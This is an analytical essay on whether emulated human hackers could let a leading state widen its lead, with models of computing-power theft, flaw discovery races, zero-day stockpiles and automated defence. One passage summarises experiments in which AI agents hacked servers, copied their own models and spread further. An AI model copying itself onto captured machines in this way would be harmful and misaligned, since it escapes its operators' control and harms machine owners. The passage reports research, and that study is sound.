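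Know-how may be only a few sentences long, so file size doesn't protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing it up, so that few people or computers hold all of it. They also recommend cryptographic methods that split a key among several holders, none of whom can use it alone. An emulation programme could likewise store an emulated person in separately encrypted parts, but would have to put the parts together to run the emulation. Thiergart and colleagues make the same point about AI models, since chips must decrypt a model's data to compute with it.

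The remaining protection is vetting and monitoring staff. The draft standard sorts employees into five tiers, with closer checks and monitoring as their access grows. It requires two people for critical operations and for unescorted entry to the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for level 5. A state programme could use its government's existing security clearances.

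These security measures slow research, partly because teams that cannot discuss their work with each other will sometimes solve the same problem separately. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the burden becomes noticeable at level 3, and the measures would probably change how an organisation works at levels 4 and 5. Their level 4 measures include a ban on outside devices in secure areas, remote work only from approved places, travel restrictions and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague might notice something odd.

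Strict security slows a rival's research, which helps the leading state whether or not it attacks. If it made the rival's researchers 20% less productive, two years of remaining work would take two and a half, and the leader would gain six months from the threat of hacking alone. A rival that skipped the precautions would work faster but risk sabotage. The 20% is only an example, since no published study seems to have measured how much such security reduces productivity.

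### When the state behind breaks in

The state that is behind can also break into its rival's programme. It has no emulated hackers, but it has human hackers, AI agents and spies. It needs to succeed only once, because it could copy whatever emulation it stole, which might well be one of the hackers that had been attacking it.

Suppose that a state would lead for 24 months if nobody stole anything, and that in each month its rival has a probability q of stealing a working emulation and being able to run it. Then

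average lead = (1 − (1 − q)²⁴) ÷ q months

With q at 3%, the average lead falls to about 17 months, and the chance that it lasts the full 24 months is slightly under half. The leader's sabotage would have to delay the rival by seven months to make up the difference.

The leader could keep q low by isolating its emulations, but hackers have to reach outside networks to do their work. A limit on outgoing data would still let them type commands and send small programs, and it wouldn't restrict the stolen files coming in. However, a rival who noticed the theft could plant malware or false information in those files, which would then reach the leader's most valuable computers. The screening that Thiergart and colleagues propose would catch some of this, but it would also slow the hackers down.

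A leader that guarded its emulations perfectly could still lose its know-how. Its most valuable secret might be how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power for a human emulation run from 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple neurons to 10³⁰ for one that tracks the state and position of each cell's proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which details matter. A rival that stole the answer, which could fit in a sentence, could stop working on every other level of detail.

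A rival that stole the knowledge of which model to build would still have to scan a brain and build the computers, so the theft would shorten the lead without ending it. The time gained would depend on how far the rival had already got. A rival with thousands of microscopes and no idea which model to build would gain years. The leader would also most want to sabotage this rival, and the rival would have strong reason to attack first.

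The fourth step of the argument therefore holds only if the leader delays its rivals by more than they shorten the lead through theft, a condition the argument leaves out. Having more hackers helps the leader delay its rivals, but limiting theft depends mostly on isolation, vetting and discipline, which a state may have or lack whether or not it has emulations.

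## Stolen computing power as a source of more hackers

Intruders can steal the use of a computer as well as the files on it. An emulated hacker running on stolen machines could capture more machines, which would be used to run more hackers, so the number of hackers could in principle grow without anyone buying hardware. The fifth step of the argument depends on this growth.

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether computer owners can enforce property rights in processing time, that is, stop other people from running programs on their machines. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can do this, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

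Eckersley and Sandberg also think the safety of openness depends on computer security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods and software would make the technology safer. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing them may be more dangerous. This is probably because open methods shorten any one state's lead but also let anyone with enough stolen machines run emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that computers can be kept secure, and tentatively recommend developing emulation with open scientific methods and free software.

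A year later, Eckersley, who was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that engineers will have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make computers secure, though he acknowledged that researchers disagree about this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, he says that today's chips leak information through their timing and power use, and that computers contain smaller components whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s.

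Stolen computers are more useful to someone who has emulations. A criminal who controls a million computers today still has to find skilled people to use them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley says that an emulation could immediately turn extra resources into extra capacity by copying itself, so 1,000 times the resources could mean 1,000 times the capacity. For hackers this is an upper limit, because searching the same software has diminishing returns.

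### A simple model of the loop

The model below is not Eckersley and Sandberg's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Hackers capture machines, the machines run more hackers, and the owners gradually take their machines back. The capture rate is

c = machines one hacker captures in a day ÷ machines one hacker needs to run on

If owners recover a share r of the stolen machines each day, then

stolen machines tomorrow = stolen machines today × (1 + c − r)

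The stock of stolen computing power grows by itself only if c is greater than r. Running the hackers faster doesn't help, because an emulation at ten times human speed captures at most ten times as many machines and needs ten times as many to run.

Suppose a state has 100 emulated hackers on its own hardware, and they keep stealing machines throughout. Each hacker needs 1,000 machines and captures 50 a day, so c is 5%. The table shows the total number of hackers if owners recover 3% or 8% of the stolen machines a day.

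| Day | Hackers if owners recover 3% a day | Hackers if owners recover 8% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 300 | 200 |
| 90 | 1,340 | 260 |
| 180 | 8,700 | 270 |

With slow recovery, the total eventually doubles about every 35 days. With fast recovery it levels off, and the state ends up with

total hackers = own hackers × r ÷ (r − c)

which is about 267 here. Theft can therefore be useful even when it doesn't feed on itself. But the gain shrinks quickly as c falls, and at a capture rate of 1% the state would end up with only 114 hackers.

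The growing case also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. By day 180 the hackers would be using about 8.6 million stolen ones. If only a million suitable machines existed, and the rest became harder to find as more were stolen, growth would stop at 500,000 machines and 600 hackers in all. Similarly, a disease spreads only while each patient infects more than one other person before recovering, and it slows as it runs out of people to infect.

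### What self-copying AI agents have done

Two experiments in 2026 tested versions of this loop with AI agents. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It used an openly available language model, small enough to run on one data-centre chip, to work out a separate attack for each machine it met. They released it into a sealed virtual network of 33 machines where they had planted common flaws. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. If it had spread at a steady rate, the number of infected machines would have grown by about 55% a day.

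That is far faster than the illustrative recovery rates above, but the conditions were favourable. To save hardware, the researchers ran the worm's model on a shared pool of their own chips, so the worm never had to rely on stolen ones in these runs. They say the timings may be optimistic as a result. In a separate test, the worm installed its model and a copy of itself on a captured machine with the right chip in 69% of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines in the main network counted as having such a chip. The worm used the other 28 to reach further targets while its model ran elsewhere. Emulated hackers would also be able to run on only some of the machines they captured, so counting captured machines would overstate the number of hackers gained.

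*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that broke into a server, copied its own model there and started the copy, which then attacked the next server. After a single instruction at the start, the chain spread to three further servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy kept making new copies at that pace, there would be more than 100 million within a day, but the supply of vulnerable machines with suitable chips would run out long before that.

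The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, no further defences and a data-centre chip supplied by the researchers. Even so, in a related test, the same model copied itself in only a third of the attempts in which it didn't refuse the task. But such abilities have improved quickly. When Air and colleagues had Anthropic's models install a copy of an open model, the version released in May 2025 succeeded in 6% of attempts and the one released in February 2026 in 81%.

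Both experiments used models that fit on one or two chips. Any captured machine with the right chip could therefore run another agent, wherever it was. A human emulation would need far more hardware in one place.

### How much hardware one stolen hacker needs

According to AI Impacts (2015), a project that researches the future of AI, participants in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates considered three levels of biological detail most plausible for a human emulation, which need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. The table converts these speeds into numbers of chips, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a high-end AI chip can do. For the lowest level, it uses the earlier figure of about 30,000 chips, which is based on memory. The last column shows how many chips each hacker would have to capture every day to keep ahead of owners who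 recover 3% a day.

| What the emulation models | Chips for one emulation | Chips each hacker must capture a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's signals and connections | 30,000 | 900 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron as well | 10 million | 300,000 |
| The cells' chemistry as well | 10 billion | 300 million |

With today's chips, the loop is conceivable only at the lowest level, and even then each hacker would have to capture as many chips as a sizeable data centre holds every month. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a much lower estimate, which judges that machines performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. If that is right, a single chip could do a brain's work, and hackers could spread from machine to machine as Air's agents did. But the estimate comes from comparing AI systems with brains on narrow tasks, which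 is a much lower standard than emulation.

Home computers are the most plentiful machines to steal. An emulation at the lowest level would need the memory of about 500,000 of them, at 16 gigabytes each, all working as one machine. Simulations of neurons usually advance in steps of a millisecond or less, and the parts have to exchange signals after each step. A message between two homes may take 20 milliseconds, so if every step had to wait for one, the emulation would run at a twentieth of human speed or less. It would then capture machines at most a twentieth as fast, and c in the example above would fall from 5% to 0.25% or less.

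Recovery would also do more damage to an emulation spread over many homes than it does in the model. If owners took back 3% of the 500,000 computers each day, the emulation would lose a computer about every six seconds, along with the small piece of the brain it was running. The hackers could keep spare copies of every piece, but those would take up more stolen machines.

Home computers do have one advantage for a thief, which is that nobody may be in a hurry to take them back. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, governments give little priority to dismantling networks of captured computers unless the networks are used for significant fraud or wiretapping. *Computing Under Occupation*, a paper on computer security, assumes that hostile groups already control a considerable share of home PCs and looks for ways to destroy the machines' economic value to them. Internet providers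 might destroy the machines' value for running an emulation by slowing direct traffic between households, without cleaning any computers, though this would also inconvenience some ordinary users.

A state could still use scattered stolen machines for work that divides easily, such as fuzzing, or for AI agents that fit on one computer. That would free some of its own chips for emulations, but only those that had been doing such work.

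### Stealing a data centre

An emulation needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, which large data centres have. These data centres are also full of identical equipment. Eckersley pointed out in August 2015 that a uniform system may be hard to break into if its owner has invested heavily in security, but that one successful break-in compromises all of it. He considered it an open question whether variety is safer.

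Using a stolen data centre unnoticed would be harder than breaking into it. At about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, 30,000 chips draw 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. The owner pays for that electricity and expects customers to be paying for the chips. Hackers might disguise the emulation as a customer's work, but somebody would eventually receive a bill for it. Once the owner becomes suspicious, staff can cut the power and recover everything in minutes, however fast the hackers think.

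If an emulation fills a whole data centre, the number of hackers grows only if each one running on stolen chips takes over more than one further data centre before the owner of the one it occupies notices. If owners notice within a week, on average, each hacker has to capture more than one data centre a week. Hackers can break into some networks within hours, but companies that own tens of thousands of AI chips have strong reasons to defend them, and relatively few such sites exist. The hackers would probably do better to take a small part of each of many data centres, if they could find enough idle chips close together.

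### When a small lead could grow

The first emulations may run on very different hardware from today's, so the growth condition is easier to apply to them if it is based on price instead of a number of chips. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 scenarios in which an emulation becomes possible once scanning, neuroscience and affordable computers have all arrived, with computer budgets between $1 million and $1 billion. To outpace a recovery rate of 3% a day, each hacker has to capture hardware worth more than 3% of the price of its own hardware every day. That threshold is $30 million a day for a billion-dollar emulation and $30,000 a day, about the price of one high-end AI chip, for a million-dollar one.

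The price depends largely on which of the three requirements arrives last. Hardware came last in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware comes last, the first project can only just afford its computers, and a million dollars buys at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers are already cheap, and a million dollars might run hundreds of emulations, or far more in some scenarios. At 1,000 emulations for a million dollars, each hacker would have to steal only $30 worth of hardware a day, and a single computer might be enough to run one emulation.

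Sandberg says these percentages rest on his own guesses, but they clarify what the loop needs. A lead is most likely to grow through stolen computing power if a late breakthrough in neuroscience makes emulation possible when many machines are already powerful enough to run a hacker each. This fits Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg adds that if hardware is the obstacle, emulations of small animals would give plenty of warning, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly. In that case, owners would have had little reason to secure their machines against emulated hackers, although AI agents may already have forced them to improve their security.

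The loop would matter most to a state that owns little hardware. A state that held 1% of the world's suitable machines and stole a tenth of the rest would have almost eleven times as much computing power as before. A state that held a quarter of them would gain only 30% by the same theft, and it could probably get as much by requisitioning data centres on its own territory, where nobody would cut the power. The first country to emulate a person would probably have many computers, so a rival with fewer that stole one of its emulations might gain more from the loop.

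The lead also has to last long enough for the number of hackers to grow. With 5% captured and 3% recovered each day, the number triples in a month and grows 87-fold in six months, if enough machines exist. A state that expected a rival to start this process would want to start first or destroy the rival's emulations early. In May 2015, Eckersley warned of similar incentives, which could lead groups of emulations that fear each other to attack first and the fighting to escalate in ways nobody planned.

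## The race between finding flaws and patching them

The companies that make the software a rival uses, the bounty hunters they pay and researchers around the world look for flaws in it in order to fix them, and many now use AI agents. The sixth step of the argument assumes that these people and the rival's own staff would find and patch vulnerabilities more slowly than emulated hackers would find and use them.

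### When more effort helps the attacker

The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance changes with the amount both sides invest, though some analysts treat it as a fixed ratio. If both sides increase their investment together, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

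They compare the problem to guarding a border. A wall along half of the border achieves little, because the attacker goes through the gap. A budget that pays for the whole wall is therefore worth much more than twice as much as one that pays for half.

In their model of hacking, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender patches it. On average, then,

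zero-days the attacker holds = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table works this out for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds equally many | Zero-days if the attacker finds all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides are equally good at finding flaws, more effort by both helps the attacker until each finds half of them. After that, more effort leaves the attacker with fewer flaws that the defender has missed. But a state that alone had emulations would face a weaker defender. Out of 100 flaws, its hackers might find nearly all while the defenders found 10, leaving it with about 90 zero-days. If its rival then acquired emulated experts who found 90 of the flaws, only about 10 zero-days would remain. In this model, the advantage would be large during the lead and could disappear soon after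 it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. They report that their conclusion still holds under reasonable changes to the model, including diminishing returns and some overlap between the two sides' discoveries. But with diminishing returns, the defender needs more effort before starting to gain, and under the logarithmic law the effort needed might be enormous.

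Overlap between the flaws each side finds helps the defender. If both sides put in equal effort and found flaws in the same order, the attacker would never hold a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think discoveries by automated tools might overlap more than discoveries by people. But overlap does little for a defender who is far behind. An attacker who found 50 flaws against the defender's 10 would hold 45 zero-days if the discoveries were unrelated, and still 40 if they came in the same order.

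The assumption about new flaws matters more, because software keeps changing. Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that even bug fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders would win decisively only if they could find most of their systems' flaws faster than new ones appeared. The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, even on machines where nobody has installed the patch. Murphy and Stone argue that the theory is of little use for understanding organisations that invest hardly anything in security, because an attacker who spends more against a defender who does not respond will keep winning.

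### Who finds a flaw first

For a single flaw, the contest is a race. Suppose that the attacker would find it at an average rate of a times a year and the defender at d times a year, and that neither gets closer to it by searching longer without success. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, use the standard result for such a race:

chance that the defender is first = d ÷ (a + d)

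A defender who searches as fast as the attacker finds half of the flaws first. The defender finds 10% first if the attacker is 9 times faster, and 1% if the attacker is 99 times faster. Hard flaws slow both sides down, but if both search in similar ways, the ratio between their rates stays the same, and so does the defender's chance of finding a flaw first. The scaling laws of discovery thus affect how many flaws each side finds in a given time more than who finds them first.

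Under the same assumptions, an attacker who finds a flaw first has an average head start of 1 ÷ d years, however fast the attacker was. This is how long the defender still needs, on average, to find the flaw. The table assumes that the defender would take a year on average to find each flaw.

| Attacker's speed compared with the defender's | Defender is first | Average time until either side finds the flaw | Average head start for the attacker |
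|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 9 times faster | 10% | 5 weeks | 10.8 months |
| 99 times faster | 1% | 4 days | 11.9 months |

The last column counts the head start as zero whenever the defender finds the flaw first. An attacker who goes from 9 to 99 times the defender's speed needs 11 times as many hackers and adds only about a month to the average head start. If the defender doubled their own speed against the faster attacker, the average head start would fall from 11.9 months to 5.9. More hackers would find flaws in days instead of weeks, but they could not stop the defender from eventually finding the same flaws.

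The defender's rate, d, depends heavily on the product. Thousands of people search a popular browser for flaws, so d is high and an attacker needs a great many hackers to be far ahead. A program that a laboratory wrote for its own use may have only a few people looking after it, so an attacker who had stolen a copy would win nearly every race.

### The queue for patches

Finding a flaw first doesn't protect anyone until there is a patch. Cosandal and colleagues include this delay in their model of the race. New flaws appear in a system at a steady average rate. The defender discovers each one after a random time and puts it in a queue, and a team with limited capacity patches the flaws in order of discovery. When the team can patch flaws only slightly faster than new ones appear, flaws wait in the queue for a long time.

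Meanwhile, attackers gather around each unpatched flaw. Some arrive on their own, and every active attacker draws in others, as happens when news of a working exploit spreads. Each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves. Attacker activity therefore grows at

growth = rate at which each attacker draws in others − rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves

Cosandal and colleagues then calculate the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before the team patches it. This number is finite only if the defender's discovery rate and the team's spare capacity are both higher than the growth rate of attacker activity.

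Their example starts with a system that meets both conditions, then doubles both sides' abilities. If the unit of time is a week, the numbers are as follows.

| | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of attacker activity per week | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate per week | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity per week | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploitations per flaw | 34 | No upper limit |

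The defender looks much better off after the change, because the average flaw now lasts less than three weeks from creation to patch, down from nine. But the doubling affects the three rates differently. At first, each attacker draws in 0.4 others a week and leaves at a rate of 0.25. Doubling the first number to 0.8 while the second stays the same makes attacker activity grow almost four times as fast. The team's spare patching capacity rises sixfold, because it can patch two flaws a week instead of one while only 0.8 new ones appear. Discovery only doubles, so it is now slower than the growth of attacker activity.

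A few flaws that escape notice for a long time then dominate the average. After 20 weeks, only about one flaw in 22,000 would still be undiscovered, but it would have about 87,000 attackers. After 40 weeks, such flaws would be rarer still, but the number of attackers on each would have grown by a larger factor. This growth could not continue forever, because the world has a limited number of hackers and computers. In practice, a small number of long-lived flaws could cause most of the damage.

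Cosandal and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. With them, a defender facing an attacker whose abilities had doubled would have to improve by a factor of more than 2.2 to keep the average finite. If each attacker had originally drawn in fewer than 0.25 others a week, equal improvements by both sides would never have pushed the system over the limit. In their alternative model, where attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, the average is finite at any speed of discovery, though it can still be high.

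A state with emulated hackers wouldn't behave quite like the crowd in this model, because it would keep its flaws secret and decide how many hackers to assign to each. The growth condition applies more directly if the hackers multiply by stealing computing power. If they capture 5% more machines each day and lose 3%, their number grows by about 2% a day. If they captured all their machines through one flaw, defenders could meet the condition only by discovering it within 50 days on average and patching it in less than 50 more.

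Cosandal and colleagues also show that a defender with a fixed budget does best by matching the discovery rate to the spare patching capacity. A rival that used AI agents to find flaws but didn't hire more engineers to fix them would gain less than expected. The problem would be worse at the start, when a new tool finds flaws that have accumulated over decades. The model doesn't cover this period because it assumes the queue is in a steady state. In the example before doubling, a team with 0.2 patches a week to spare would need almost five years to clear a sudden backlog of 50 flaws.

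### How long a stockpile lasts

A state that leads in emulation could stockpile many of the flaws it finds. Their value would depend on how long they stay secret, and especially on how often others independently rediscover them. The best-known measurements come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report based on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016.

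Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability last 6.9 years on average after somebody first finds the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people found and published 0.87% of the flaws in their collection in a typical 90-day period, about 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

Ablon and Bogart found that none of the characteristics they examined, such as the type of flaw or the platform, clearly predicted how long a flaw would last. A state therefore could not pick flaws that were sure to survive, and would do better to collect those that were easiest to find or most useful. Exploits that the collection's owners had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which favours a state that finds its own.

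The evidence has weaknesses. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws become public, while governments most want to know how often their adversaries secretly find the same flaws. A commentary from the think tank BASIC argues that the annual figure is too low, partly because it leaves out important third parties, and gives the median life as 5.07 years. The data also end in March 2016, before AI agents could search software on a large scale. Many defenders can now search far more code than the people whose discoveries Ablon and Bogart counted.

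If rediscovery continues at a constant rate of h a year, then

share of the stockpile left after t years = e^(−h × t)

An annual loss of 5.76% corresponds to an h of about 0.059. The table shows what would happen if defenders found flaws at 1, 10 or 100 times that rate. The last column is for a state that adds 1,000 new flaws a year.

| Rediscovery rate | Left after 3 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Stockpile after 2 years of adding 1,000 a year |
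|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the RAND data | 99% | 94% | 89% | 1,890 |
| 10 times faster | 86% | 55% | 31% | 1,170 |
| 100 times faster | 23% | 0.3% | Almost none | 170 |

The first row may be too optimistic, because RAND's own survival figures imply that a quarter of the flaws disappear within 18 months. A flaw can also become public without being rediscovered, for example when the person who found it publishes it.

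At the slow rate, a stockpile would outlast any plausible lead. At the fastest rate, it would hold only about two months' worth of finds at any moment, and the state's hackers would have to keep searching just to replace losses. The rate would probably rise sharply when the rival got its own emulated experts, so a state that expected its lead to end would be tempted to use its zero-days while they still worked.

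Some flaws in the stockpile would be more likely to be rediscovered than others. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap was low partly because people who keep exploits private look for different flaws and use different methods than people who publish what they find. Flaws that AI agents miss and only an expert would notice might stay secret until rivals could put as many experts on the same software.

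A stockpile would also endanger its owner. The leading state's own ministries and laboratories probably use many of the same products as its rival's, so the flaws it keeps secret would remain open on its own computers. It could protect itself without telling the maker, for instance by changing its own copies of open-source software, but an observant rival might notice the change and work out the flaw. Ablon and Bogart think a low chance of rediscovery can justify keeping a flaw, while others argue that any chance may be too much if the damage would be severe. Emulated hackers would make secrecy more attractive during the lead, because the rival would be less likely to find the same flaws soon, but the leader's exposure would grow as the rival caught up.

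### Whether defenders can run out of flaws

If a defender could remove every flaw, the attacker's speed would no longer matter. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when repeated testing and repair achieves this. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but the mathematics applies to any finite list of flaws.

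They prove that a defender will eventually remove every flaw on a fixed list under three conditions. In every round of testing, each remaining flaw must have at least some minimum chance of discovery. Each discovery must lead to a repair that works, and later changes must not undo earlier repairs. Their proof also limits how long this takes. If there are N flaws, and each has a chance of at least p of discovery in every round, then a defender who wants the chance that any flaw remains to be at most q needs no more than

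rounds = ln(N ÷ q) ÷ p

Suppose that software has 1,000 flaws, that even the best hidden has a 1% chance of discovery each week, and that the defender wants to be 95% sure that it has found them all. The formula gives about 990 weeks, or 19 years. With a million flaws it gives 32 years, so the total number makes little difference. With a chance of 10% a week instead of 1%, finding 1,000 flaws would take less than two years. The time depends mostly on how hard the hardest flaw is to find, and the oldest evidence on software testing suggests that large programs contain flaws of almost every degree of rarity.

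Real software breaks these conditions in several ways. Ablon and Bogart describe "immortal" vulnerabilities, which stay open even after discovery because the product's maker no longer issues updates. Majumdar and Chavan show that testers can still eventually succeed as the chance of discovery falls over time, but only if it doesn't fall too fast. A product that testers gradually abandon may therefore keep some flaws for ever.

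New features cause a different problem because they add to the list of possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan find that when this list keeps growing, the defender can eventually repair each flaw and still have some flaw open at every moment. That may be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in. A rival could stop the list from growing by freezing the software on its most important computers, but it would have to go without new features.

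Repairs that remove a whole family of flaws help much more. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who picks one attack at random in each round. With 1,000 flaws that each need a separate repair, the tester would need about 7,500 rounds on average to find them all. If the flaws fell into 50 equal families and one repair fixed a whole family, the tester would need only about 225 rounds to find a flaw in every family. Rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors is an example of such a repair, although it can introduce other kinds of mistakes. A rival with fewer and slower experts than the attacker could gain more from a few of these repairs than from trying to keep up with the attacker one flaw at a time.

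### Making an attack not worth the effort

The rival doesn't necessarily have to win the race. Majumdar and Chavan also model an attacker who decides how much effort to spend after seeing how good the defence is. The attacker gives up when

defender's discovery rate × repair rate after a break-in ≥ value of access × search productivity ÷ cost of effort

Here value means what access is worth to the attacker per unit of time, and search productivity means how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw. Suppose a defence is just strong enough to deter human attackers, and emulation then makes hacking effort 100 times cheaper. By Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, there would now be a 90% chance that the attacker breaks in before the defender finds the flaw. To restore deterrence, the defender would have to increase the product of its flaw-finding rate and its repair rate after a break-in 100 times,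 for example by becoming ten times faster at both. They note that a defender may reasonably decide that deterrence costs more than the losses it would prevent.

A similar problem appears in an older model, from *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), in which an attacker makes repeated, independent attempts on one system. The attacker spends most on moderately vulnerable systems, because well-protected ones aren't worth attacking and badly protected ones need few attempts. If success is worth ten times the cost of one attempt, the attacker gives up once each attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of working. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, the defender has to reduce that chance to 0.1% to make the attacker give up.

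That may be easier than it sounds, because the effects of independent barriers multiply. If an attacker has to get past all of them and each stops 90% of attempts, adding two more cuts the chance of success 100-fold, which cancels out the cheaper attempts. The rival could add barriers without finding any particular flaw. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggest that defenders may shift the balance in their favour by assuming that intruders will get in and designing systems to limit the damage.

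The calculation fails if the barriers share a weakness, such as the same operating system or the same administrator's password, because one flaw may defeat several at once. Emulated hackers would also learn from each failed attempt, unlike the attacker in the model. And a state that valued a rival's emulation programme highly enough would keep trying at odds that would discourage a criminal.

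## What automated defence has achieved and where it lags

AI systems can already find flaws and write patches in minutes or hours. People still check most of the findings, decide whether to accept a patch and install it, and those steps take weeks or months. Emulated hackers would therefore face defenders who can write patches quickly but install them as slowly as ever.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

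DARPA's contest tested systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl. Zhang and colleagues report that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them themselves, so that a language model could not have seen them in training. A system proved that a flaw existed by submitting an input that triggered it, and earned more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

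According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 80% of those they found. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. These numbers are small, but C matters more to a defender, because most operating systems are written in it and it allows memory errors that Java prevents.

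DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a judgement on somebody else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. A single team's cost per flaw was probably lower, since several teams often worked on the same flaws. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper on making the finalists' systems usable outside the contest, notes that a single run without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, a run as long as the final would exceed a team's whole budget.

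Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to systems that broke down, rather than to differences in skill. Two systems stalled, probably because the compiled files for one program, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space. Another ran out of memory in its central scheduler, and from then on produced only repeated proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 in all. Two teams got only 32% and 23% of their patches right, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad ones on a few challenges. An organisation that installed such patches unchecked would break its own software.

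The contest also made the work easier than it would be in a laboratory. The scored projects came with small test programs that feed inputs to the code, and the organisers did not score five projects that lacked them. A laboratory's own software often has no such programs. A system's task in the contest also ended when it submitted a patch, so nobody had to install it.

### Early access for defenders

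In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model its researchers had run on OpenBSD. It wanted defenders to search their code before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

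The partners soon found flaws faster than anyone could deal with them. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how far work on the serious flaws had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
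| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that had not been checked, which maintainers had asked to receive in that state. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that it was probably unaware of some patches, but accepted that its reports were adding to the burden on an overloaded system.

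Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings about five months after the programme began. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, though the company's dashboard gave 421. Even at 421 fixes every five months, and assuming one finding in ten is false, maintainers would need more than 20 years to clear the queue. Garrity works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so the true pace may be better. Many of the findings also matter less than the model's ratings implied. Among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

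The queue of unfixed findings would be a tempting target for a state with emulated hackers, because stealing it would provide thousands of flaws without any searching. Such a state could also review the findings quickly. If an expert needed eight hours per finding, 10,000 emulations running at human speed could review all 26,153 in about 21 hours, while 100 people working ordinary hours would need about a year.

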